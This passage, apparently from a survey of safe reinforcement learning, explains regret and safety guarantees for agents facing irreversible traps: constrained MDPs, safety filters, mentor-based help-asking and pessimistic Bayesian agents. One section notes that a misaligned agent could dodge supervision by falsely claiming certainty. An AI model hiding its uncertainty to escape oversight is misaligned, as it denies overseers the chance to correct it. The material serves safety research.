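They also consider an agent that knows how low a safe policy's cost can be but doesn't know any such policy. This agent exceeds its cost budget in early episodes, but its total excess stays below a constant however long it runs. That total is a signed sum, though, so episodes under budget cancel episodes over it. With a budget of 25, an episode with an expected cost of 1,000 is 975 over, and 39 episodes with zero cost cancel that excess. Stradi and colleagues object that avoiding a collision today does not repair yesterday's crash, and they count only the amounts over budget.

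### Zero violation by tossing a coin

The algorithm of Stradi and colleagues tries untested policies before it knows whether they are safe. At the start of each episode it tosses a weighted coin, and follows either the known safe policy or the one it wants to test. In the first episode it assumes the worst about the untested policy, a cost of 1 on every step. If the known policy costs c⁰, it follows that policy with probability

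(H − τ) / (H − c⁰).

For the rover, this is 975/995, or about 98%. The other 2% of the time, it drives at random for the whole mission. Even if random driving overturned it immediately, the expected cost would be 0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 1,000, or exactly 25 with unrounded probabilities. The episode therefore counts as having no violation, even though the rover would then have a one-in-fifty chance of being wrecked on its first mission.

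As the agent gathers data, its estimates improve and it can test promising policies more often. This works only if each episode starts with a working rover, whatever happened in the last one, so Plaut and colleagues list both papers as assuming periodic resets as well as a safe policy. For an agent that gets one unbroken run, *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) proves a weaker result, in which regret and total violation both grow roughly as √T.

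The agent must also observe the cost of each step it takes. It can learn to avoid a jolt that its sensors record, but not slow damage to a bearing that nobody measures. Stradi and colleagues let the rewards change arbitrarily between episodes, but require the dynamics to stay the same and the costs to come from one fixed distribution. If the sand gets softer in winter, cost estimates made in summer no longer support the guarantee.

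Stradi and colleagues consider a known safe policy a mild requirement, since many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that breaks no constraint. That is reasonable for a bidding program in an advertising auction, but for a rover in the shade, somebody would first have to check that doing nothing is safe.

Some theorists require each action to be safe, which rules out the coin toss. Sridharan and Yoo (2024) do this in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, and give the agent an initial set of safe actions because learning would otherwise be impossible. They also proved that no safe algorithm can bring its average regret down to zero if those actions reveal too little about the others. For example, a rover confined to a plain may never learn whether the slope beyond it is firm.

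### The price of a small margin

*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) gives the best bound so far for agents that must meet the budget in every episode. Zuo and Stradi distinguish the slack d of the policy the agent is given from ρ, the largest slack any policy could have. Their algorithm first looks for a safer policy. It estimates ρ optimistically, tests candidate policies with the weighted coin, and stops when it can show that one has at least half the estimated slack. That policy then replaces the given one as the safe option in the coin toss.

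The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the size of the problem, and assumes that ρ is below 1. All three guarantees hold with high probability and concern expected cost.

| What the agent has at the start | Total overspend in T episodes | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| No safe policy, though one within the budget exists (Stradi and colleagues) | √T | √T |
| No safe policy, though one with slack exists (Stradi and colleagues) | 1/ρ⁴ | √T/ρ² + 1/ρ⁴ |
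| A policy with slack d (Zuo and Stradi) | None | √T/ρ + 1/(dρ) |

A "constant" violation can still be enormous. If ρ is 0.02, then 1/ρ⁴ is 6.25 million. If an agent starts with a safe policy of slack d = 0.001, the last row gives a regret of about 100,000 over a million one-step episodes. Relying on the original policy throughout gives a bound of √T/d, which is a million and therefore uninformative.

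Zuo and Stradi also proved that no algorithm with zero violation can improve on the last row by more than constants and logarithms. This matters to a designer who uses the budget to limit disasters. Suppose the only cost is 1 for destroying the rover, and the budget is 0.001 per mission. The chance of losing the rover is then at most one in a thousand per mission, but it can reach 63% over a thousand missions. Since costs can't be negative, neither d nor ρ can exceed 0.001. The lower bound then implies that after a million missions, over which the budget would have allowed a thousand lost rovers, the agent is in the worst case still losing a fixed share of the achievable reward.

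Other recent results show the same dependence on slack. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) shows that the data sufficient to find a near-optimal policy that strictly meets its limit grows as one over the square of the slack, so cutting the slack to a tenth raises that amount a hundredfold. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Polyak Feasibility Steps* (2025) studies a simpler problem, in which the agent picks a point each round and the constraint applies to every point rather than to an average. An agent that knows a strictly safe point can meet the constraint in every round. Without one, the guarantee starts only after a number of rounds proportional to log T, where T is the total number of rounds, which is too late if the first violation can be fatal.

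### Overriding unsafe actions

With a model and a bound on its error, a designer can guarantee the safety of each run and not just the average. Suppose the next state is f(x, u) + w, where x is the present state, u the action, f the model's prediction and w the error. The designer doesn't know w but knows a set W that always contains it. A reachability calculation then finds the states from which the system can stay safe:

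1. Start with every state that is not itself harmful.
2. Remove any state where, for each available action, some error in W could take the system outside the remaining set.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove.

From every remaining state, at least one action keeps the system inside the set for any error within the bound. By induction, a system that starts inside the set can stay there forever. A safety filter checks each action the learner proposes and replaces any that could take the system outside. Researchers who work with finite-state models often call such a filter a shield. The learner can try any action that is sure to keep the system in the set, even a poor one.

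The calculation quickly becomes too large as state variables are added. With 100 values per variable, two variables give 10,000 grid points and six give a trillion. A barrier function avoids the grid. It is a formula h(x) that is negative in every harmful state, and wherever it is zero or more, some action keeps it from becoming negative for any model error within the bound. The filter only has to check that h won't become negative, but somebody must first find such a formula and prove that it meets these conditions.

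Tube-based model predictive control, which Brunke and colleagues describe, builds the error bound into the planning instead. The controller plans with the model alone, but keeps the plan some distance inside the safety limits. A second controller holds the real system within a "tube" around the plan. For example, if errors can push a drone at most 30 centimetres off its planned path, the plan stays at least 30 centimetres from every wall.

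### Braking for an obstacle

Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with a vehicle on a straight line and a fixed obstacle ahead. The vehicle is moving at speed v and can change its acceleration every T seconds. Its filter allows an acceleration a only if

gap − ε > [v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2vT)] / 2B,

where ε is a margin for sensor error and B is the braking the vehicle can rely on. The right-hand side is the distance it would cover by accelerating at a for T seconds and then braking to a stop.

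Suppose the vehicle is moving at 10 metres per second and its learner chooses an action every half second. The model gives a braking power of 6 m/s² with an error of at most 1, so the filter uses B = 5. The sensor reads 17 metres to the obstacle and may be off by 1, so the filter assumes 16. Accelerating at 2 m/s² for half a second and then braking to a stop would take 17.35 metres, so the filter blocks that action. Coasting for half a second and then braking would take 15 metres, so the filter allows it. After coasting, the vehicle has at least 11 metres left and needs 10 to stop.

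As long as the filter brakes fully whenever it refuses an action, the vehicle never hits the obstacle. Each action the filter allows leaves enough room to stop afterwards, and full braking uses no more than that room. A barrier function for this example is h = gap − v²/2B, the distance that would remain after braking to a stop.

Suppose that gravel cuts the true braking power to 4 m/s², outside the assumed range. The filter still allows the vehicle to coast. When it starts braking with 11 metres left, it needs 12.5 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 3.5 metres per second with its brakes fully on. The weak braking would reveal the error only when it was too late to stop.

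A more cautious bound would have prevented the crash, but it would also have required the vehicle to keep a greater distance from the obstacle. With B = 5, the vehicle may coast at this speed when the sensor reads more than 16 metres. With B = 2, the reading must be more than 31 metres, and with B = 0.5, more than 106. If the designer can't rule out a complete loss of braking, a moving vehicle with an obstacle ahead is never in the safe set.

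Hunt and colleagues checked their general formula with KeYmaera X, a program that proves statements about systems combining physical motion with discrete decisions. They proved that every state on a run is safe if four assumptions hold throughout it:

- The object detector locates every relevant object to within ε.
- The system starts in a safe state, and always has a safe action available after a series of safe ones.
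- The model of the surroundings allows for whatever actually happens.
- The model of the agent's own behavior does too.

They call these assumptions "mild and reasonable for most practical systems". The third is hard to justify on unfamiliar ground, such as the sand that trapped Spirit.

In four simulated test worlds, the learner never entered an unsafe state, even where breaking the rules would have earned more reward. The worlds were so visually simple that pasting a single picture of each object onto a background was enough to train the detector. The tests therefore show that the filter works when its assumptions hold, but give little evidence that those assumptions would hold on a road.

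### Starting without a controller

Engineers who learn to control an unknown system usually begin with a stabilizing controller, a rule that keeps the state from growing without limit. Chen and Hazan (2020), in *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, worked out what it costs to start without one, and with no simulator or resets either. They studied one of the simplest classes of system, in which

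x_{t+1} = A·x_t + B·u_t + w_t.

Here x_t is a list of d_x numbers describing the state, u_t is a list of d_u control settings, w_t is a bounded disturbance, and A and B are fixed matrices that the agent doesn't know. They assume that the system is controllable, so without disturbances, an agent that knew A and B could bring the state back to zero from anywhere within k steps. The system therefore has no traps.

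The bounds depend on the size of the system, which they define as L = k·d_u + d_x + G + β + κ. G limits how steeply the costs rise, β limits the size of A and B, and κ measures how hard the system is to steer. With high probability, the regret of their algorithm after T steps is at most

2^{O(L log L)} + Õ(poly · T^{2/3}).

O(L log L) means at most a constant times L log L, Õ also hides logarithms, and "poly" is a polynomial in L and in a measure of how hard the stabilized system is to steer. For strongly convex costs, which curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, √T replaces T^{2/3}. They also proved that for every algorithm, including randomized ones, there is a system on which the regret is at least

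2^{Ω(L)},

where Ω(L) means at least a constant times L. This holds even without disturbances. The two exponents differ only by a logarithmic factor, so the exponential cost is unavoidable.

The algorithm incurs this cost at the start. It applies one control setting at a time, each so much larger than the last that its effect far outweighs all earlier effects, and estimates A and B from the results. It then computes a stabilizing controller, uses it to bring the state, which is enormous by this point, back down, and switches to an existing learning method.

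For the lower bound, Chen and Hazan fill A with random numbers and let the agent add any control it likes directly to the state. An agent that knew A could cancel the motion in one step, but this agent learns only how A acts on directions it has already tried. Each new state has a part that points in an untried direction, and with high probability the squared length of that part at least doubles at every step. With d state variables, this continues for d/8 steps, and the total cost is at least 2^{d/8 − 1}. For 400 variables, the cost exceeds 500 trillion within 50 steps, compared with about 41 for an agent that knew A.

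A real machine would break long before its state grew that large, even though no state in the mathematical model is a trap. The bound describes the worst system of a given size, and engineers usually know enough physics to rule out most of the random matrices in the proof. If they also know a stabilizing controller, earlier methods achieve the T^{2/3} bound without the exponential start-up term. Chen and Hazan leave open whether an agent without such a controller could match their regret bound using control signals that are not exponentially large.

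## Can asking for help take the place of knowing the environment?

An agent that knows no safe policy can ask a mentor for one. At the fork, a single answer from someone who knows the environment is enough. It is harder to let the agent ask less and less often without running into dangers that the mentor never showed it. Several theorems prove that this is possible, though their requirements differ greatly. In all of them, the agent may start out ignorant of its environment, but the mentor must know what to do there, and the agent needs some way to tell when an old answer still applies.

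### An advisor who stays out of traps

Kosoy calls this setting delegative reinforcement learning. In each round, the agent either acts or delegates to an advisor, who acts in its place. The agent sees the advisor's action and the resulting state. Kosoy knew of no earlier regret bound for an agent that uses human help to avoid traps.

The agent starts with a list of N hypotheses, each of which describes both how the environment works and how the advisor behaves in it. One of them must be true, an assumption known as realizability. The advisor must also be "ε-sane", which means that in every state it avoids any action that destroys long-run value, and has a probability of more than ε of taking an action that is best in the long run. The algorithm repeats four steps:

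1. At the start of each interval of a fixed length, draw a hypothesis at random according to current beliefs, and adopt the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, check whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, take it. If not, delegate.
3. Update the beliefs using the new state and anything the advisor did.
4. Drop any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a cut-off η.

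Because the advisor never enters a trap, an action that passes the check in step 2 is safe whichever remaining hypothesis is true. At the fork, the hypotheses are "left is safe and the advisor goes left" and "right is safe and the advisor goes right". Suppose the rover draws the first hypothesis and plans to go left. Under the second, the advisor would never go left, so the rover delegates. The advisor goes left, which rules out the second hypothesis, and the rover never has to delegate at this fork again.

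The agent delegates only when its remaining hypotheses differ about what the advisor might do, so it gains, on average, at least about η·ε of information each time it watches the advisor act. It has only ln N to learn in total, so it delegates at most about ln N/(ηε) times.

Step 4 prevents a very improbable hypothesis from making the agent delegate forever, but it also makes the agent take calculated risks. The agent may drop the true hypothesis, with probability as high as η(N − 1), and may then enter a trap.

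Kosoy measures time by the horizon 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent takes into account. With η chosen to suit the horizon, total regret grows as the horizon to the power 3/4, and the number of delegations grows as the horizon to the power 1/4. Ignoring constants, a horizon of 100 million steps gives a regret of a million units and about a hundred delegations.

The constants matter, though, because the bound for any single environment grows as N to the power 1.5. Suppose there are 100 candidate maps and two actions, and the advisor picks the best action a quarter of the time. Even if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1 and non-fatal errors cause no loss, the bound guarantees nothing until the horizon exceeds about 28 trillion steps.

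The agent can outperform its advisor because regret is measured against the best possible policy, and the advisor only has to choose well occasionally. For example, if an advisor chooses randomly among safe driving routes, the agent learns which routes are safe and then sticks to the fastest one.

### Asking while there is something to learn

A finite list of MDPs poorly describes a world that changes over time or never returns to the same state. Cohen and colleagues designed Mentee for the class of environments in their theorem about destruction, which includes every environment whose probabilities a program can compute. Mentee also has a list of policies the mentor might be following, which must include the real one. Its initial beliefs about the environment and mentor must have finite entropy, which limits how much it has to learn. For example, if it starts with 1,024 equally likely combinations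 of environment and mentor policy, the entropy is ten bits.

When Mentee acts for itself, it takes whatever action its beliefs rate highest. It leaves all deliberate exploration to the mentor. Before each step it estimates how much it would learn, about the environment and the mentor together, if the mentor took over for m steps. It does this for every m and defers with probability

β = Σ_m Σ_{k<m} [1/(m²(m+1))] · min(1, c·V_{m,k}/m).

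V_{m,k} is the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps of mentoring, and c sets how readily Mentee asks for help. The sum includes recent estimates so that a promising period of mentoring has a chance of lasting all m steps.

Cohen and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, Mentee's chance of deferring, β, goes to zero and its value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. The first result holds because if β kept rising above some fixed level, the agent would gain an infinite amount of information, but only a finite amount is available. The second holds because once the mentor has nothing left to teach, Mentee correctly predicts what the mentor's policy would earn and what its own will earn, so it would switch if the mentor's were better.

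Like asymptotic optimality, this guarantee compares policies only from the agent's current state, so it holds even after Mentee has fallen into a pit. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only the exploration is safe. The agent may still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it generalizes badly from what it has seen.

In an experiment, an approximation of Mentee navigated a 10-by-10 grid with reward dispensers and traps. Each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 on every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise wandered at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee beat its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq, while deferring to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

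*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) added a rate of convergence. Its agent's hypotheses must also include the true environment. The agent hands control to a mentor at random moments and whenever its predicted value falls below a threshold. In the long run, the agent's value is close to or above its best mentor's on all but about T^(2/3) of the first T steps, which would be about 10,000 of the first million.

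However, the mentors must be in control much of the time. With a discount factor of 0.99, a random handover to a mentor around step one million lasts about 230 steps, and the agent then keeps control for only about 100 steps before the next one, so mentors are in control about 70% of the time. By step one trillion, their share falls to about 4%. This guarantee, too, compares policies only from the agent's current position.

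### Carrying an answer to the next situation

All these agents reason about explicit hypotheses, which quickly becomes intractable in a complex environment. Plaut, Zhu and Russell replaced the hypotheses about the environment with an assumption they call local generalization: what the mentor did in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in situation x, and let π be the mentor's policy. For any two situations x and x′, the assumption is that

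|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between them. Suppose the mentor has shown the rover how to cross a 12-degree slope, and the rover now faces one of 12.5 degrees. If L is 0.01 per degree, repeating the earlier action adds at most half a percentage point to the risk that the mentor would have run.

Distance here need not be physical. In Plaut and colleagues' example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the assumption could fail for an encoding that records only size. It could still hold if the encoding placed spots on either side of 3 mm far apart.

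Local generalization resembles the Lipschitz assumptions behind safe expansion, and it follows from them when the mentor is optimal. But it does not require a safe starting set, because the mentor supplies the safe actions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that without an assumption of this kind, an agent cannot reliably avoid catastrophe, even when the mentor's policy comes from a class that is ordinarily easy to learn.

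### When an agent must keep asking

In this model, the agent sees a situation in each round and either chooses an action itself or asks the mentor and takes the mentor's action. It never observes μ, because in real life people see whether a crash happened, not how likely it was. Its score is its chance of surviving the whole run, and its regret is the mentor's chance minus its own. The aim is for both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks to go to zero as the planned run gets longer.

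In general this is impossible. For any agent that asks for help in a share of situations that goes to zero, the worst-case regret goes to 1, so in the worst case the mentor is sure to survive and the agent is almost sure not to. This holds even if the situations are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and even if the agent knows L and the whole sequence of situations beforehand.

For example, suppose L is 1 and the line from 0 to 1 is divided into 30,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the other carries a risk that rises from zero at the edges to one in 60,000 in the middle. A separate coin toss for each section decides which action is safe, so an answer about one section gives no information about the others.

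An agent with 1,000 questions for a million steps can ask about at most 1,000 of the 30,000 sections and has to guess in the rest. Each guess has, on average, about a one in 240,000 chance of killing the agent, but over the whole run these risks add up to about 4, which leaves a 2% chance of survival. This result depends on the number of sections. With only 1,000, the agent could ask about all of them, and with a million, local generalization would make each wrong guess so much less dangerous that the agent would survive 88% of the time.

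### Mentors whose policies can be learned

The example works because the mentor might be following any of 2^30,000 policies. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary sense. Learning theorists have two standard measures of learnability, which are easiest to define when there are only two actions.

The VC dimension of a class of policies is the size of the largest set of situations on which the class can produce every possible pattern of actions. For example, the class of policies "go slowly on any slope steeper than s", with a different threshold s for each policy, has VC dimension 1. The rover can go slowly or fast on any single slope, depending on the threshold, but no threshold makes it go slowly on the gentler of two slopes and fast on the steeper.

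The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner, who hears the right answer after every guess. It is infinite for thresholds on a continuous scale, because the opponent can always choose a slope between the steepest one known to be "fast" and the gentlest one known to be "slow", and declare the learner's guess wrong.

The positive theorem requires either a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension and some randomness in the situations, so that no opponent can choose them with perfect precision. The algorithm has two parts. One is Hedge, a standard method that keeps mistakes rare by giving each candidate policy a weight and lowering the weights of those that contradict the mentor's answers to occasional random questions. The other is a rule that limits the harm from each mistake by asking the mentor whenever the situation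 is farther than a set distance from every earlier situation in which the mentor chose the action that Hedge now recommends.

If n numbers describe a situation, then over T steps the regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, over a million steps with n = 1, the agent asks 100,000 questions and its chance of survival is within 0.01 of the mentor's. With n = 10, it asks 720,000 questions and the gap is 0.52.

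### Earning reward without resets

An agent may avoid catastrophe without achieving anything else. Plaut, Zhu and Russell ended by asking whether an agent with only one attempt at an MDP with irreversible actions could keep both its regret and its number of questions sublinear. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* shows that it can. Plaut and colleagues know of only two earlier regret guarantees for multichain MDPs with outside help, Kosoy's and one by Maillard and colleagues (2019). Both require a finite number of states, but the new theorem does not.

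Regret here is the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state and each follows its own path. If the mentor reaches the plain and the agent falls into the pit, regret grows with every later step. Unlike Mentee's guarantee, this measure therefore includes the reward lost by falling into a trap.

The proof turns an ordinary learner into a safe one through a chain of three reductions:

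1. Take a learner that hears the right answer after every guess, and let it ask at random on about k of the T steps instead. Its expected number of mistakes grows by a factor of at most T/k.
2. Add the rule that it must ask whenever no earlier answer recommending the same action lies within a distance ε. Each remaining mistake then adds at most L·ε to the risk of catastrophe.
3. Put the same algorithm, unchanged, into an MDP. If its total added risk is at most R, its regret is at most (T + 1)·R.

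The last reduction splits regret into what the agent loses by being in worse states than the mentor and what it loses by acting worse than the mentor would in the same states. The total added risk limits how far the agent's chances of being in various states can drift from the mentor's. Since no step is worth more than 1, the agent loses at most R per step from this drift. The algorithm never observes the risks, so its bound holds for every risk function that satisfies local generalization, including ones that Plaut and colleagues build from the environment's transition probabilities. They can therefore treat drift as a kind of catastrophe.

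For a million steps, states described by one number, L = 1 and a Littlestone dimension of 1, the theorem's settings are k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), about 32,000 random questions, and ε = T^(−1/(n+1)), or 0.001. A learner with full feedback would make at most one mistake. This one asks at random on about one step in 32, so it makes at most about 32 mistakes on average. Each mistake adds at most 0.001 to the risk, for a total of at most about 0.032, and multiplying by a million steps gives a regret of at most about 32,000.

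For a Littlestone dimension d and any n, the same multiplication gives

T · (L·ε) · (d·T/k) = d·L · T^(2 − 1/(n+1) − (2n+1)/(2n+2)) = d·L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

The bound on the number of questions has the same exponent. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Numbers describing a state (n) | Exponent | Regret over a million steps | Steps until average regret falls to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
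| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | 10¹² |
| 5 | 11/12 | 320,000 | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 21/22 | 530,000 | 10⁴⁴ |

The mentor can earn at most a million units in a million steps. When ten numbers describe the agent's situation, the bound allows the agent to lose more than half of that maximum and to ask for help on more than half of its steps. Most real agents would need more than ten numbers to describe their situation.

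The exponent arises because the number of questions needed to cover the state space grows as (1/ε)^n, not because of traps. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko (2012) got the same exponent for infinite-state MDPs in which every error is recoverable. Starting with a set of recorded demonstrations could reduce the number of questions considerably. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it has to compute a large set of representative policies.

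### Does the mentor know the new ground?

A mentor-relative guarantee is only as good as the mentor. If the mentor survives 90% of missions, an agent with a regret of 0.03 survives at least 87%. An agent that follows its mentor into the pit has no regret. Spirit's drivers had years of experience driving on Mars, and the rover still broke through the crust.

A mentor can sometimes protect an agent from a danger that neither understands. Cohen and colleagues observe that people may never take certain disastrous sequences of actions, because those sequences are complicated and unfamiliar, yet would fail to recognize them as disastrous. Their mentor therefore demonstrates actions instead of judging the agent's proposals, since a person might approve a strange plan that they would never have thought of carrying out.

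This protection depends on habits that have proved safe. In a first-contact deployment, nobody has acted in the new conditions before, so the mentor is extrapolating too. Plaut, Zhu and Russell reply that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that where none exists, "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether". That is sensible advice, but it leaves their theorem no help where nobody knows what to do. Liaw and Plaut's abstaining agent works without a mentor but requires a harmless way to abstain.

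### Waiting for an answer

In these models, the environment does not change until the mentor replies. A rover on Mars may wait around forty minutes for an answer from Earth when the planets are far apart, but it can usually park while it waits. But a car moving at 10 metres per second travels 20 metres in the two seconds a person might need to take over.

Plaut suggests that the agent should act cautiously until help arrives, by doing nothing or by switching to a fallback policy, a way of acting that the designer assumes is safe. That would work for the parked rover. But it requires some of the prior knowledge that the mentor was supposed to replace, because somebody must already know that the fallback is safe in an environment nobody has seen.

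The mentor's time is limited too. In the one-number example, the agent asks at least once every 32 steps on average. At one step per second, a single agent would keep one person busy. In longer runs, the agent asks for help on a smaller fraction of steps, but within a run of known length it asks its random questions at the same rate until the end.

Plaut concedes that asking for help may become impractical when there are too many agents per supervisor, but argues that nobody should deploy agents in high-stakes domains without being able to supervise them at least partly. Plaut also expects commercial pressure to lead some companies to do so anyway, and so studies caution without a mentor.

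### Judging what is similar

To decide whether to ask, the agent must compute the exact distance to its earlier questions. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. But they point out that the agent needs only these distances, not L or the encoding in which local generalization holds.

But the agent has to use the distances in that encoding. A rover that compares places by slope and colour would treat crusted sand as familiar after crossing firm sand of the same colour, and would not ask for help. The theorem also assumes that the agent observes the complete state, which for this rover would include the strength of the ground under the crust.

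The agent can run without knowing L, but calculating the bound's numerical value requires it. If L is 32 instead of 1 in the million-step example, the bound exceeds a million units and guarantees nothing. As with the Lipschitz constants in safe expansion, no set of observations can prove that a proposed L is large enough.

Plaut also points out that a near miss between two cars is almost identical to a collision, yet only the collision is irreparable. It is hard to account for this with a limit on how fast risk can change between similar situations. Plaut leaves open whether standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs measure anything like the similarity the theorems need, and reports at best moderate success in getting a game-playing agent to ask for help at the right moments.

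### Will the agent ask?

An agent could avoid supervision by claiming to be certain. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent, one pursuing goals its designers did not intend, would probably do this. Plaut therefore proposes using requests for help as part of the training meant to align the agent, not as a way to catch a misaligned agent after deployment. If training leaves the agent unsure of its true objective, it has a reason to ask, because the answer helps it pursue that objective.

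The theorems are not evidence for or against this reply. Their agents cannot hide their uncertainty, because they ask according to a rule the designer wrote into the algorithm. A neural network trained to ask has no such rule that anyone can inspect, and it may have learned to ask only in the kinds of situations where its training rewarded asking. Its designers would need separate evidence that it will also ask in situations unlike those in its training.

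## Does pessimism about unknown dangers give a guarantee?

Pessimism gives a guarantee if the agent's hypotheses include the true environment and the danger is simple enough to describe. Under those conditions, a pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to cause a harm, even one that its designers never thought of. But the agents for which this has been proved are either too slow to run or impossible to compute, and a strictly pessimistic agent avoids many new things that are harmless.

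### Acting on the weighted whole

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which gives each hypothesis about the environment a probability. Each observation updates these probabilities to a posterior. The agent values a plan by averaging the plan's value over all hypotheses, weighted by the posterior. A Bayes-optimal agent follows the plan with the highest average. It needs no special rule for exploring, because the average already includes the value of what it could learn.

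Cohen and colleagues give an example in which such an agent is right to explore early and to stop later. One action always earns ½. A second action either never earns anything, or earns 0 before some unknown step i and 1 at every step from then on. The agent assigns probability ½ to "never" and 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to each starting step i = 0, 1, 2, …, so step 0 gets ¼. Its discount factor is 0.9.

Always taking the first action has a value of 0.5. Trying the second action once, at step 0, has a value of

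0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

so the agent should explore. Now suppose it tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing. That rules out every starting step up to 100 and raises the probability of "never" to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, less than the 0.5 the agent can earn safely, so it stops exploring. If the second action starts paying at step 101, the agent will never find out. It is not asymptotically optimal, but it also avoids having to try everything.

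In discussion, Kosoy has argued that where there are traps, approximating Bayes-optimality is the only obvious natural standard. If the prior includes both sides of the fork, no algorithm can bring its average regret to zero. Bayes-optimality requires only the best choice given the agent's beliefs. Even that is NP-hard to compute as the numbers of states and hypotheses grow, so Kosoy's main question is which approximations are tractable. Kosoy suggests being optimistic about uncertainty that is easy to resolve and pessimistic about uncertainty that is hard to resolve.

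Kosoy's critic, who would rely on sensible starting beliefs (priors), pointed out that animals got good priors through selection among many. Kosoy replied that a theory of intelligence should explain why an agent does well in our particular world. The critic partly agreed, accepting that selection explains why animals have good priors but not why any simple prior works well in our universe. The comparison with evolution is not reassuring for a first encounter with unknown ground, because selection works through the deaths of animals with bad priors, and a designer with one rover can't test priors that way.

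### A prior can justify almost anything

AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by Marcus Hutter, is Bayes-optimal for a prior that gives some probability to every environment a program can compute. Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that an unlucky choice of such a prior can make AIXI follow almost any policy.

The construction starts from an ordinary prior, any computable policy π and a small number ε. It adds a "hell" hypothesis, which makes the same predictions as the ordinary prior while the agent follows π, but says the reward will be 0 forever once the agent departs from π. The agent assigns probability 1/(1 + ε) to hell and the rest to the ordinary prior.

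With ε = 0.01, hell has a prior probability of about 99%. The expected value of departing from π is then at most 0.0099, so the agent follows π as long as π's value under the ordinary prior is above 0.01. Following π produces no evidence against hell, because both hypotheses predict the same observations, so hell's probability never changes.

A "dogmatic" prior can make a Bayes-optimal agent stay parked forever or keep driving across crusted sand. This prior rules out no environment, so the true one is still among the hypotheses. Realizability alone therefore doesn't make the agent competent or safe.

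Leike and Hutter consider such priors unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. A prior of this kind depends on a choice of programming language. One could require a language that translates easily into some reference language, but then someone has to choose the reference language. They also note an exception for ergodic MDPs, where an agent that looks further and further ahead eventually acts optimally whatever its prior.

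Extra exploration can also overcome a bad prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts for a while as if it were true. But this method leads the agent to try everything, including traps.

### The pessimistic agent

Fear of an imaginary hell can also protect an agent. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that repeats four steps:

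1. Rank the models of the environment by posterior probability, and keep the most probable ones until together they cover more than a fraction β of the total.
2. Value each plan by the lowest value that any kept model gives it, and choose the plan for which this worst case is best.
3. Draw one model of the environment and one model of the mentor at random from current beliefs, and calculate what that mentor would earn there.
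4. Defer to the mentor if that figure beats the plan's worst case by more than a random margin, or if the worst case is zero. Otherwise, follow the plan.

Suppose the rover can cross a patch of sand or drive around it, and has three models of the sand.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior probability | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Value of crossing | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Value of driving around | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

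A Bayes-optimal rover values crossing at 0.874 and crosses. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic rover keeps the first two models, values crossing at 0.8, and also prefers to cross. With β = 0.99, it keeps all three, values crossing at 0, and prefers to drive around.

Cohen and Hutter proved that this agent, like Mentee, eventually does at least as well as its mentor and defers with a probability that goes to zero. They assume that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's policy, and that real rewards never fall below some positive number.

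Their safety result is the "Probably Respecting Precedent" theorem. It covers any event E that a program can recognize quickly enough from the history up to and including the latest action. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w),

where w is the prior probability of the true environment. The number c compares that with the prior probability of a "twin" environment, which behaves identically until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards.

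Until E happens, no observation can distinguish the true environment from its twin, so the twin's posterior stays at c times the true environment's. The true environment's posterior may fall through bad luck, but the chance that it ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k. If β is close enough to 1, the twin will therefore probably stay among the kept models for the agent's whole life. Any plan whose next action would cause E is then worth zero in the worst case. The agent chooses a different plan or, if every plan is worth zero, defers to the mentor. This argument reverses the proof of the "Try Everything" lemma, where the imagined reward after the next crossing was perfect.

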